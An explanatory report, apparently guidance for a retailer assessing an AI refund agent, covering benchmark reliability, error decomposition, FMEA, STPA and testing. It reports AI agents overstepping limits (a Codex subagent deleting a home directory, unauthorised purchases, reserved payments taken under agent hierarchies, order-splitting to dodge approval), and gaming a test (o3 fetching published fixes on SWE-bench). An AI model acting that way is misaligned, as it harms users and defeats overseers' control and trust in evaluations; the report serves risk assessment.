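Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. An airline agent has only a few sensible ways to handle a cancellation request, so it tends to take the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent searching the open web may read a reworded question slightly differently, choose another search, and move further from the answer at each step. If this explanation is right, the retailer could make its agent less sensitive to wording by giving it fewer actions to choose from. That would fit the fixed sequences of tasks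 that most of the companies in Pan and colleagues' interviews had adopted. The Princeton study did not directly test whether fewer actions would have this effect.

### Broken rules and wrong amounts

The airline benchmark is the closest of these tests to the retailer's business. GPT-4o checked each run for actions such as changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, or giving in to a customer who demanded an exception to the policy. Newer models broke rules in far fewer runs. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and GPT-5.5 in 5.

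Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The retailer's check of each refund against the order total would catch some of these errors, but it's harder to check with software whether a customer's story justified an exception.

The study's severity ratings may not match a company's own. GPT-4o scored the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low, up to 8 as medium, and above 8 as high. They instructed GPT-4o to score the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, so a data leak normally counts as medium. The retailer, which loses $20,000 from each such leak, would rate it high.

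The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's five violations had an average weight of 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1, so at least one must have been rated high. The ratings also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation, and they leave human checks to later work.

### Erratic and systematic failures

If an agent gives the wrong answer to the same request every time, a tester can find the problem in one run. If it gives the wrong answer now and then, one run may miss it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two parts of a model's error, using the statistical terms bias for the systematic part and variance for the erratic part:

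error = bias² + variance

Suppose a customer is owed $60. An agent that always pays $50 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. An agent that pays $50 half the time and $70 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but its average payment is $60, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, with both summed over all the questions. It is 0 for the agent that always pays $50 and 1 for the agent that alternates.

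For multiple-choice questions they use a version based on probabilities. If y is the correct answer, f the probabilities that the model gives in one run, and f̄ a normalised average of those probabilities over many runs, then:

average cross-entropy(y, f) = D(y ‖ f̄) + average D(f̄ ‖ f)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias, the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer. The second is the variance, the typical distance from that average to the answer from a single run. The pattern was similar when the analysis was repeated with squared error and with simple right-or-wrong scoring.

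The researchers took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. They used science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the repair. They tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

Incoherence rose on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. To test that possibility, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

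This doesn't mean that a deployer should make its agent think less. Longer reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence, because a model may write more in runs where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly. Some of the measured variance also came from the prompt, because each sample on the science and general-knowledge questions included different worked examples. A deployer that keeps its instructions fixed would remove that part of the variance.

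Larger models had lower error overall. In the Qwen3 family they were also more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy.

A rise in incoherence is easy to misread, because it is a share of the error and can go up while the error goes down. The Princeton figures for τ-bench provide an example. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, its failure rate on that task splits as follows:

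1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is bias squared and the second is variance. On the 26 airline tasks, incoherence is about 8% for Claude 3 Haiku, 13% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for GPT-5.5. Across the three models, the failure rate fell from 80% to 40% to 21%, and variance also fell slightly. GPT-5.5 has the highest incoherence only because it has far fewer systematic failures. Three runs per task are too few to measure variance well, and they make all three incoherence figures too low by the same proportion.

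Hägele and colleagues predict that as AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They extrapolate from question sets, coding tasks and a small artificial experiment, using models that developers have since replaced. Some evidence also points the other way. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) reports that the best of 18 leading models reliably finished only about half of roughly 1,000 business tasks. It describes the failures as stable and shared by the leading models, rather than random. The test included more than 75,000 runs, or about four per model on each task. But de la Gueronniere built it for Toloka, which has a commercial interest in it, and the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

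Both findings could be right about their own tasks. The mix of failures varies by model even within the airline benchmark. At least 21 of GPT-5.2's 31 failures came from tasks it failed in all three runs, compared with 6 to 9 of GPT-5.5's 16.

The mixture of erratic and consistent errors affects which safeguards will work. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model reduced incoherence, so the retailer could have its agent decide each refund three times and pay only if the decisions agree. This would take extra computation and catch many erratic errors, but not the mistakes that copies of one model share. The decisions also have to be compared before the agent acts, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't always be undone. If several leading models really do share failures, checking decisions with another company's model will help less than the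 retailer might hope.

### How researchers sort failures into kinds

Deployers can't identify what went wrong from accuracy and consistency scores. They need a taxonomy, which is a list of failure modes with rules for telling them apart. Researchers can build one from failures that others have described, or choose the categories and then count how often each occurs in recorded runs.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes drawn from published work. Five concern reasoning, such as contradicting an earlier statement or repeating a step without finishing. Five concern the input, such as ambiguous requests, lost conversation history, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The last five concern the surrounding system, including calls to tools that don't exist, answers that break a business rule, and cost-cutting measures that make answers worse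 in ways that are hard to notice.

The breadth of this list is useful because a retailer that thinks only about wrong decisions might overlook the possibility that a cheaper backup model is answering some of its customers. The categories overlap, however, because some describe causes and others describe effects. If the refund agent reads an old policy page and pays for an item returned after 45 days, a reviewer could reasonably file the failure under conflicting instructions, factual inaccuracy or a broken business rule.

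Overlap like this makes counts hard to trust unless different people put the same failure in the same category. A common check is Cohen's kappa, which compares the raters' agreement with what they would reach by chance. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 failed refunds into two equally common kinds and agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so they reached 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, and kappa is 0.6. A low kappa would mean the retailer's count of each failure mode depended heavily on who did the sorting.

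The τ-bench analysis takes the other approach. Rabanser and colleagues wrote their rules for airline customer service in advance and specified what counted as a violation and what didn't, such as an agent refusing a cancellation because the policy forbids it. GPT-4o did the rating and had to quote evidence from the record for every violation it found. This produces counts, but only of the kinds of violation on the list. Because no humans validated the ratings, nobody knows how often trained reviewers would have agreed with them.

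Vinay's list is more useful to a deployer for identifying possible failures, but the Princeton rules are a better model for counting them. Neither gives a frequency that the retailer could copy into its own risk assessment.

### What published results can tell a deployer

The published results are most useful for showing what kinds of failure occur. Every model in the Princeton study gave different results when it repeated some tasks, and wrong amounts were the most common violation across models from three companies. The retailer can reasonably expect both problems from its own agent and plan for them before testing.

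Rates of failure carry over much less well. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the tasks, tools and surrounding software were different. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup for each benchmark and warn that another could produce a very different reliability profile. The retailer would be wrong to apply GPT-5.5's rate of 5 violations in 78 airline runs to its own 10,000 requests and plan for 640 violations a month, because its customers ask for different things, in different proportions, under different rules.

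Errors in a benchmark can also look like failures of the agent. When the Princeton team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' accuracy rose markedly and their calibration improved, because those tasks had counted confident, correct answers as mistakes. Leaked answers, by contrast, make an agent look better than it is. A deployer comparing two published scores should therefore check whether they come from the same version of the test.

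Developers could fill some of these gaps, but customers usually see little of how a commercial model works. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence partly because the usual interfaces to these models don't expose the internal data that other methods need. They also couldn't confirm whether recent gains in calibration came from deliberate training, because the companies keep their training methods private. The researchers want developers to publish reliability profiles alongside accuracy. These profiles would help a deployer choose between models, though they would describe performance on the developer's tests rather than on the deployer's work.

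Published results also go out of date quickly. The Princeton team had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it released the final version, and the models in the incoherence study are older still. A deployer choosing a new model will often have no independent reliability results for it. Results for the previous version are a weak substitute, since GPT-5.5 had half as many failures as GPT-5.2 on one benchmark.

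Rabanser and colleagues are more optimistic about such tests. They match three known incidents to their measures and conclude that systematic evaluation could have revealed each weakness before release. The incidents were a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation, illegal advice that a New York City chatbot gave businesses, and the Replit database deletion. Their conclusion is plausible, since a test of whether an agent asks before buying something might well have exposed Operator's weakness. But they already knew what had gone wrong when they made the match, and they did not run their tests on those systems. A tester working before release would have had to think of the right rule to test and then see the agent break it.

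The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, which a refund agent will face because some customers will try to talk it into refunds they aren't owed. And the study is far too small to find rare failures. If an agent exposed customer data once in every 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing this in 78 runs would be less than 1%.

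## Listing how the planned system could fail and what would follow

Published results suggest which kinds of failure to look for, but the retailer still has to work out how each could arise in its own refund process and what damage it would do. It can do much of this on paper, before the agent handles any requests. It first needs a precise description of the planned system, because the same model fails in different ways depending on its tools and permissions.

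### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools, permissions and conditions for which a deployer assesses a system. The retailer's might cover customers who are logged in to their own accounts and write in English about orders from the past 90 days. The agent may search the policy pages, read that customer's orders and the warehouse's returns record, and pay refunds of up to $200 each and $30,000 a day in total. It runs one dated version of the model with fixed instructions. It stops paying refunds if the order database goes down, and staff handle everything outside the envelope.

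Evidence from one configuration may not hold for another, so Pan, Hong and Xie want deployers to document every change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. If the retailer gives its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, it has a new system to assess even though the model is the same, because a fraudster could use that tool to divert someone else's parcel.

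A narrow envelope is easier to assess. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) favours agents built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything. But if 30% of the retailer's requests fell outside the envelope, staff would have to handle 3,000 a month. That would cost at least $12,000 a month if each request took at least as long as a review, which costs $4.

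The envelope also protects the retailer only where software can detect what falls outside it. Software can easily check whether a customer has logged in, but it's much harder for it to recognise a request that raises a question the policy doesn't address, and the agent may answer that request as confidently as any other.

### What to ask the vendor

Only the companies that supply the model, the agent software and the tools know certain facts about the system. The retailer should ask them for these facts in writing and decide in advance what it will do if they don't answer.

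| Ask the vendor for | If the vendor will not say |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, any backup model, and notice before either changes | Assume that either can change at any time, and rerun a fixed set of test cases every day |
| The tests behind its performance claims, including the tools, instructions and number of runs | Give the claims no weight |
| What each tool can read, change and send, and what each access token allows | Assume that the tool can do anything its credentials permit |
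| Whether anyone verifies the information a tool returns | Treat it as untrusted text that may contain errors or an attacker's instructions |
| Logs of every model call, tool call and handoff | Route the agent's actions through the retailer's own software and record them there |
| Which actions customers can undo, and for how long | Treat every action as irreversible |
| Known failures and past incidents | Assume that the product shares the known failures of similar ones |

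A vendor's silence matters most when a failure could be severe. If nobody will explain what a payment tool can do, and the retailer can't limit the tool from outside, the retailer should leave it out. The retailer can accept more uncertainty about a tool that only reads the public returns policy.

Standard formats don't yet supply these answers. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but Doshi and colleagues point out that its tool descriptions include only minimal, optional notes about what a tool does. They propose three compulsory labels stating what the tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified. Because a label is only as reliable as the company that wrote it, they suggest that businesses use tools from trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels. With an accurate label on the company's access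 token, PocketOS's founder would have known that the token could delete production data.

Vendors sometimes publish useful warnings. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder. A subagent, a second agent to which Codex had delegated work, deleted most of the user's home directory. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in its published safety documentation for the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that the model could go beyond what a user intended and take destructive actions. A deployer that had read this warning could have listed "deletes files outside the project" as a possible failure and restricted which folders the agent could change.

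### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process one function at a time and lists how each could fail. The aerospace and car industries use FMEA widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. The work needs a team because no single person knows the whole process. The retailer's team would need refund clerks, warehouse staff, payment engineers, and people who understand fraud and privacy.

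One function of the refund agent is to pay each approved refund once, and one failure mode is paying twice. This could happen if the payment system sends the money but its confirmation arrives late, so the agent tries again. The local effect is a second payment request. The wider effect is that the customer receives twice the money, and an outage that delays every confirmation might cause hundreds of double payments. A nightly search for duplicate payments would detect the failure, but only after the money had gone. A better control is to give each refund decision its own number and have the payment system reject any number it has already paid. Rejecting any second payment on the same order would block valid refunds, because a customer may return two items from one order in different weeks.

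Pan, Hong and Xie sort the failures of AI systems into four levels, which help a team look beyond the model. The first level covers technical components, such as the model itself or the search that feeds it. The second is the operational loop, in which the agent plans, acts and reads the results. This loop can fail when the agent skips a check or retries without limit. The third is the agent's conduct, which can fail when the agent does something nobody authorised. The fourth is the network of agents, or the way people govern it, where information or responsibility can get lost between parts.

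Each row in the following table is an invented entry for the retailer's worksheet, with one entry for each level. The last entry assumes the retailer splits its agent into one that reads requests and one that pays.

| | Technical component | Operational loop | Agentic conduct | Network and governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Find the current return policy | Pay each refund once | Read only the customer's own orders | Hand a case from the reading agent to the paying agent |
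| Failure mode | Uses the old 60-day policy | Pays twice | Opens a stranger's order | Leaves out "staff must approve first" |
| Cause | The old page is still in the document store | A confirmation arrives late and the agent retries | The search tool accepts any name | The reading agent shortens the case to a summary |
| Local effect | Wrong return window in the agent's working text | Second payment request | Stranger's details in the working text | The paying agent treats the refund as approved |
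| Effect on the retailer | Pays refunds on purchases 31 to 60 days old | Loses the value of the refund, perhaps many times in an outage | Loses $20,000 if the details reach the customer | Makes payments that nobody authorised |
| Detection | Compare each purchase date with the policy | Look for repeated decision numbers | Compare the records opened with the customer's account | Compare payments with staff approvals |
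| Control | Delete the page and check dates in ordinary code | Payment system rejects a repeated number | Database returns only that customer's orders | Payment system requires the approval record itself |

Each control works outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were untrusted software.

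The levels overlap, like the categories in Vinay's list. Pan, Hong and Xie accept that one incident can involve all four, so the retailer shouldn't spend long choosing a column. Their own FMEA table has 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. It leaves out the function and the effects, which each deployer has to supply.

### The usual risk score and its replacement

To rank the failures on a long worksheet, FMEA teams have traditionally scored each one from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

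Suppose the retailer's team scores the exposure of customer data 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and an ordinary wrong refund 3, 6 and 5. Both sets of scores multiply to 90, although the first failure could threaten a small retailer and the second is a routine cost.

Multiplying the scores doesn't work because they only rank failures. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) makes this objection, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. If each extra point for severity meant ten times the harm, and each extra point for occurrence meant ten times the frequency, the data exposure would do 100 times as much harm on average as the wrong refunds, but its score would still be 90.

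A one-point disagreement can also change the score by very different amounts. When occurrence and detection are both rated 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the score. When occurrence is rated 3 and detection 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds 24.

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the VDA, which represents German carmakers, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its combination of scores to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. According to Quality Digest (2020), severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. Relyence, which sells FMEA software, explains that a high priority obliges the team either to recommend an improvement or to record why the existing controls are good enough.

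The old method was less lax than its arithmetic suggests, because it required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. The new tables still depend on the scores people enter. If the retailer knows its costs, it would be better to rank failures in dollars, using both the worst month and the average month.

Some developers have begun to use FMEA on working agents. Boston, Hanson and colleagues adapted it to sort the warnings from an agent system that checks company accounts (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026). They ran an early version of the system 220 times on synthetic documents, some containing deliberate errors. Their rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, so only about one finding in 43 needed human attention.

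That reduction is weak evidence that people saw the right findings. Documents with deliberate errors produced the same pattern of warnings as clean ones because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the difference. Four of the five researchers also work for a company in this business. Even so, their experience gives the retailer a reason to list failures at the connections between systems and fix them before measuring how well the agent decides.

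### Unsafe actions when nothing has broken

Unlike FMEA, which starts from parts and functions that can fail, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from actions that can do harm, even when every part works as designed. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) summarises the steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of each controller and what it controls, showing the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. They then look for circumstances in which a command would be unsafe and trace how those circumstances could arise.

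In the refund system, the agent is a controller and "pay this refund" is one of its commands. The analysts would ask what happens if the agent doesn't pay, pays when it shouldn't, pays too early or too late, or stops partway, perhaps after refunding only one of two returned items.

One unsafe action is paying a refund when the parcel has arrived but nobody has opened it. A full description names the controller (the agent), the command (the refund), how the command is unsafe (the agent gives it when it shouldn't), the context (an unopened parcel) and the hazard (the retailer pays for goods it may not have got back).

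Suppose the warehouse scans each parcel on arrival and marks the return as "received". Staff inspect the contents a day later and enter the result in a separate system. A customer sends back an empty box. The agent treats "received" as confirmation that the goods are back and pays the refund. The scanner, database, agent and payment system all work as designed, but the inspection result never reaches the agent.

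The remedy is to have the payment system hold each refund until it receives a satisfactory inspection result. The retailer then has to connect the two systems and accept that refunds will take a day longer. A check against the warehouse's record of returned parcels would not have helped, because that record shows only that a parcel arrived. An FMEA team might find the same problem if someone asked what "received" meant. STPA may lead a team to it more directly, because the team has to ask what the agent needs to know before it acts.

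Researchers have started to apply STPA to systems built on language models. Doshi and colleagues applied an adapted version to a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments and emails the people affected. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the nature of the appointment to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and reading the calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone.

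They first listed what each person wants from the agent, such as privacy, and the loss that could follow if the person didn't get it. They then wrote requirements to prevent those losses and turned the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. A rule can forbid a sequence of actions, require one, allow one without asking, or make the agent ask the user first. The retailer could forbid the agent from putting one customer's data in a message to another, require a ledger entry after every refund, allow small refunds after inspection, and require staff approval for exceptions to the policy.

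Doshi and colleagues tested their rules with a program that searches every sequence of actions up to a certain length in a simplified model of the system. The program quickly found ways to leak private data when the rules were absent. It found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a sample of test runs, but it applies to the simplified model rather than a working agent. It also assumes correct labels. If a medical appointment is marked as public in the calendar, the rules will allow the agent to share its details.

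*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identified include a model call that nobody logs, documents attributed to the wrong model version, and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. All three arise in the software and procedures around the model, so a more accurate model would not remove them.

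### Errors in a chain of steps

A refund takes several steps, and small error rates can add up. If the agent needs eight steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is:

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

With eight steps, about 8% of refunds would go wrong. With 20 equally reliable steps, 18% would. To keep the overall error rate at 5% with eight steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.4% of the time.

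The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that nothing later in the process corrects them. The agent would get 99% of refunds right if the same difficult 1% of requests caused every error at every step, and exactly 92% right if no request had more than one error. If a check caught and repaired half the errors at each step, the agent would get about 96% right.

Whether failures are independent matters far more when a deployer multiplies error rates to show that a backup will work. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors will together miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but 5% if they miss the same errors. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that the agents fail independently.

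The 99% is also an assumption, because deployers usually measure a step on correct input. In use, the step may receive an earlier step's mistake or an incomplete summary. Both become more likely when several agents share the work.

### Failures between agents

In their guide for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues use invented examples to describe six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all.

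In a cascading failure, one agent's mistake becomes the basis for the next agent's work. For example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents then buy materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand. In a communication failure, two agents use the same word differently. One reports that a damaged electricity substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail, but another tells customers they can use power normally. Agents can also fail to take account of what information other agents have or what they are about to do, which Reid and colleagues call deficient theory of mind. For example, one agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% and ends the surge.

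Agents can agree on a wrong answer for two reasons. Those built on the same model may all miss the same fraud, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Agents may also adopt an error that one of them stated confidently, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. A deployer would see the same unanimous wrong answer in both cases, but having each agent decide before it sees the others' answers would help only with conformity bias.

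The sixth problem is conflicting goals. Suppose one agent must keep products in stock and another must save cash. When the cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A reviewer who checked each agent only against its own target would find both doing well.

These examples show what to look for but not how often such failures happen. Xu and colleagues measured one of them, in which a user's restrictions get lost as agents hand work to each other. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks agents to prepare work but reserves some actions. In one task, agents must check supplier payments and draft a batch without issuing any payments until the user approves. The agents have the tools for both the permitted and the reserved actions, and nobody tries to trick them.

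A single agent took a reserved action without authorisation in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents above the agents doing the work, and 19.8% with three levels. The two extra levels increased the number of tasks completed by about 5 in every 100. Networks of equal agents with no supervisor kept the rate of unauthorised actions below 1%, but finished only about 86% of tasks.

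Xu and colleagues can't attribute the increase to depth alone, because the deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs. They conclude that the failure comes from coordination rather than the model. But their case study suggests the model matters too, since a strong lead agent with weaker agents under it took unauthorised actions in 12.5% of tasks, against 0.6% for a team of strong agents. In any case, the retailer can't test one agent alone and assume a team of them will behave just as well.

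Xu and colleagues also tested two ways to preserve the restrictions. Checking each pending action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions down the chain blocked much of the required work and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. The retailer's payment system should therefore check the staff approval itself rather than an agent's account of it.

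Permissions can also go wrong when one agent has more access than the person it is helping. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with an employee's assistant that can read only a public directory but can query a specialist agent that can read full records. The employee never asks for private data, and the test checks whether the specialist's reply contains it anyway. Limiting which fields the specialist can read for that employee is safer than telling it not to share private data.

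*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks over 6,864 runs, far above the 1% that Xu and colleagues found for single agents. Its tasks are based on real incidents and put agents under pressure, and ordinary pressures led to more violations than instructions planted by an attacker. Whichever figure is closer to the retailer's case, the retailer should list "exceeds its authority to get the job done" as a possible failure, and it should have a reason for using two agents when one would be enough.

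### Where such lists go wrong

Many lists of failures are too general to use. "Hallucination" could be listed by any company with a language model, and nobody could design a control from it. "Tells a customer that the warranty covers water damage" is specific enough to test. A team that starts from a published taxonomy has to rewrite each entry as a failure that could happen in its own process, and drop the entries that don't apply.

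Scores may be guesses that look like measurements. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes its severity ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements, but a reader who copies them into a worksheet may leave out that warning. Experts also disagree about scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes separately before they met. For half of the modes, their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. They settled the final scores by consensus, which added no new evidence.

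A chatbot can fill in a worksheet in minutes, but it has no better source for the scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, finds language models useful for suggesting failure modes but inconsistent at estimating scores. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes models that produced baseless figures for engineering documents and presented them convincingly. The retailer could use a model to suggest entries and leave the frequency column blank until it has data.

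The most serious problem is the failure that nobody thought of. Two hospital teams listed what could go wrong when staff give the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and Shebl and colleagues compared their lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident reported, which neither team had listed. The numbers are small, and hospital staff don't report every incident, but the teams had overlooked something that happened regularly on their own wards.

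They may have missed it because they mapped the steps that staff carry out and asked how each could go wrong, which makes it easy to forget that a step might not happen at all. STPA's question about what follows if a controller does nothing might have helped, and so would the incident reports. Before finishing its list, the retailer should go through its complaints, disputed card payments and records of clerks' past mistakes, and show the list to people who didn't write it.

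Even a good list will be incomplete. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each event by its cost and adds up the results. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that this is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list all the events, especially when attackers adapt. It recommends designs that don't depend on a complete list, such as several different layers of defence and a safe state that the system enters when something unusual happens. The retailer's cap on daily refunds is a simple example of such a design.

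## Measuring failure rates and severity on the deployer's own cases

The retailer's worksheet lists ways the refund agent could fail, but the retailer still doesn't know how often each failure would happen, and the vendor can't find out on its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains why in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which distinguishes verification, checking a system against its specification, from validation, checking whether it suits a particular use. A vendor can do verification alone, but validation requires knowing how the system will be used. A developer understands its model but is unlikely to see how each customer will use it. The retailer has to do the validation because it knows its customers and its refund policy.

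NIST has since drafted two documents that could help. AI 800-2, which it presented in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), is for technical staff at deployers as well as developers and outside evaluators. Its practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose, but suggests they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

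NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) introduces a method for designing a customised assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Pan, Hong and Xie summarise its four stages as stating the objectives, constructing an evaluation for the context, applying the measurements, and questioning the evidence. A customised assessment is closer to what the retailer needs, because no public benchmark contains its refund policy.

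Both documents still appear to be drafts. Comments closed in March 2026 for AI 800-2 and in October for AI 200-2. A final AI 800-2 may be hard to recognise because the NIST centre that wrote it has a new name, and the centre's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), has a number from a different series.

### Building an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile so that testers could run software on each kind of case in the same proportions as its users would.

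The retailer can build a profile from a year of refund records, since a shorter period might miss the returns after Christmas. It sets aside requests outside the agent's operating envelope and sorts the rest by factors likely to affect the decision, such as the reason for the refund. If the reasons weren't recorded, staff can read a random 1,000 requests and sort those. The categories shouldn't be too fine. Five reasons, three price bands and two sales channels make 30 types, so a test of 600 cases would average only 20 of each.

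Old records show how customers dealt with clerks, and they may deal with an agent differently. An agent that answers within seconds at any hour may attract requests that people previously didn't bother to make, and fraudsters may try it far more often than they would risk with a person. The retailer should correct the profile using the requests that arrive in the first weeks of a pilot. It should also test some of the requests it set aside, to check whether the agent hands them to staff as intended.

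The following table uses invented numbers to show a profile and two ways to draw a random sample of 600 cases from it. The proportional sample has the same share of each case type as the profile, while the equal sample has 120 cases of each type.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Failures, proportional sample | Failures, equal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted item | 60% | 7 of 360 | 3 of 120 |
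| Damaged or faulty item | 20% | 10 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| Parcel never arrived | 12% | 7 of 72 | 12 of 120 |
| Part of a discounted set | 5% | 4 of 30 | 15 of 120 |
| Warranty claim | 3% | 2 of 18 | 12 of 120 |
| All | 100% | 30 of 600 | 51 of 600 |

The proportional sample gives the overall failure rate directly, at 5%. But it has only 18 warranty claims, so one more failure among them would raise their failure rate by almost 6 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point in the equal sample.

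The equal sample's total of 51 failures in 600 is 8.5%, which is much too high because the sample contains too many of the harder requests. To correct for this, the retailer multiplies the failure rate for each type by that type's share of requests and adds up the results:

0.60 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 7.5% + 0.12 × 10% + 0.05 × 12.5% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 5.1%

The equal sample gives a slightly less precise overall rate because it includes fewer of the most common requests. A reasonable compromise is to sample in proportion but set a minimum for each type, and then weight the results.

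The retailer can also use the failure rates for each request type to estimate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes, without running another test. If a courier strike raises the share of missing-parcel requests from 12% to 30% and the other types shrink in proportion, the same sum with the new shares gives an expected failure rate of about 6.1%. This works only if the strike doesn't also make each missing-parcel request harder to decide.

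### Deciding what counts as a failure

Pan, Hong and Xie hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The definition has to come before the test, because people who have already seen an agent's answers find it easy to excuse the bad ones.

The failure rate also depends on whether handovers to staff count as failures. If the agent decides 30 of 600 cases wrongly and hands over another 40, the rate is 5% without handovers and 11.7% with them. The retailer might reasonably count a handover as correct when the policy doesn't cover the case and as a failure when the case is routine. It could also report handovers separately, since each one takes staff time. If it chooses after the test, whoever wants to launch the agent will prefer the definition that gives 5%.

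For each case, the retailer should write down the acceptable outcomes, the actions the agent must not take, and the severity class of each likely failure (such as minor, moderate, or severe). One case might read: "Pay $60 once the inspection is complete. Do not open any other customer's order. Paying before inspection is a moderate failure." A tester can then check the payment and the log of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

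Clerks make mistakes, so their recorded decisions are an imperfect answer key. If 2% of those decisions were wrong, an agent that got every case right would appear to fail on 2% of them. It's safer to have two experienced staff members decide each case separately, without seeing the old decision, and a third settle any disagreement. They will also find cases where the policy supports two answers. The retailer should clarify the policy or accept both answers, because otherwise the test would measure how often the agent guesses the same way as the staff in those cases.

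### Keeping cases the vendor has not seen

An agent can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. NIST caught OpenAI's o3 model doing this on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in published software. The model fetched the latest version of the software from the internet and read how someone else had fixed the problem.

If a retailer tests a refund agent by replaying last year's requests against a copy of today's order database, the agent could see the outcome by accident, because the record may already show "refund paid, 3 May". The tester has to restore each order to its state when the customer wrote, and remove any notes clerks added later.

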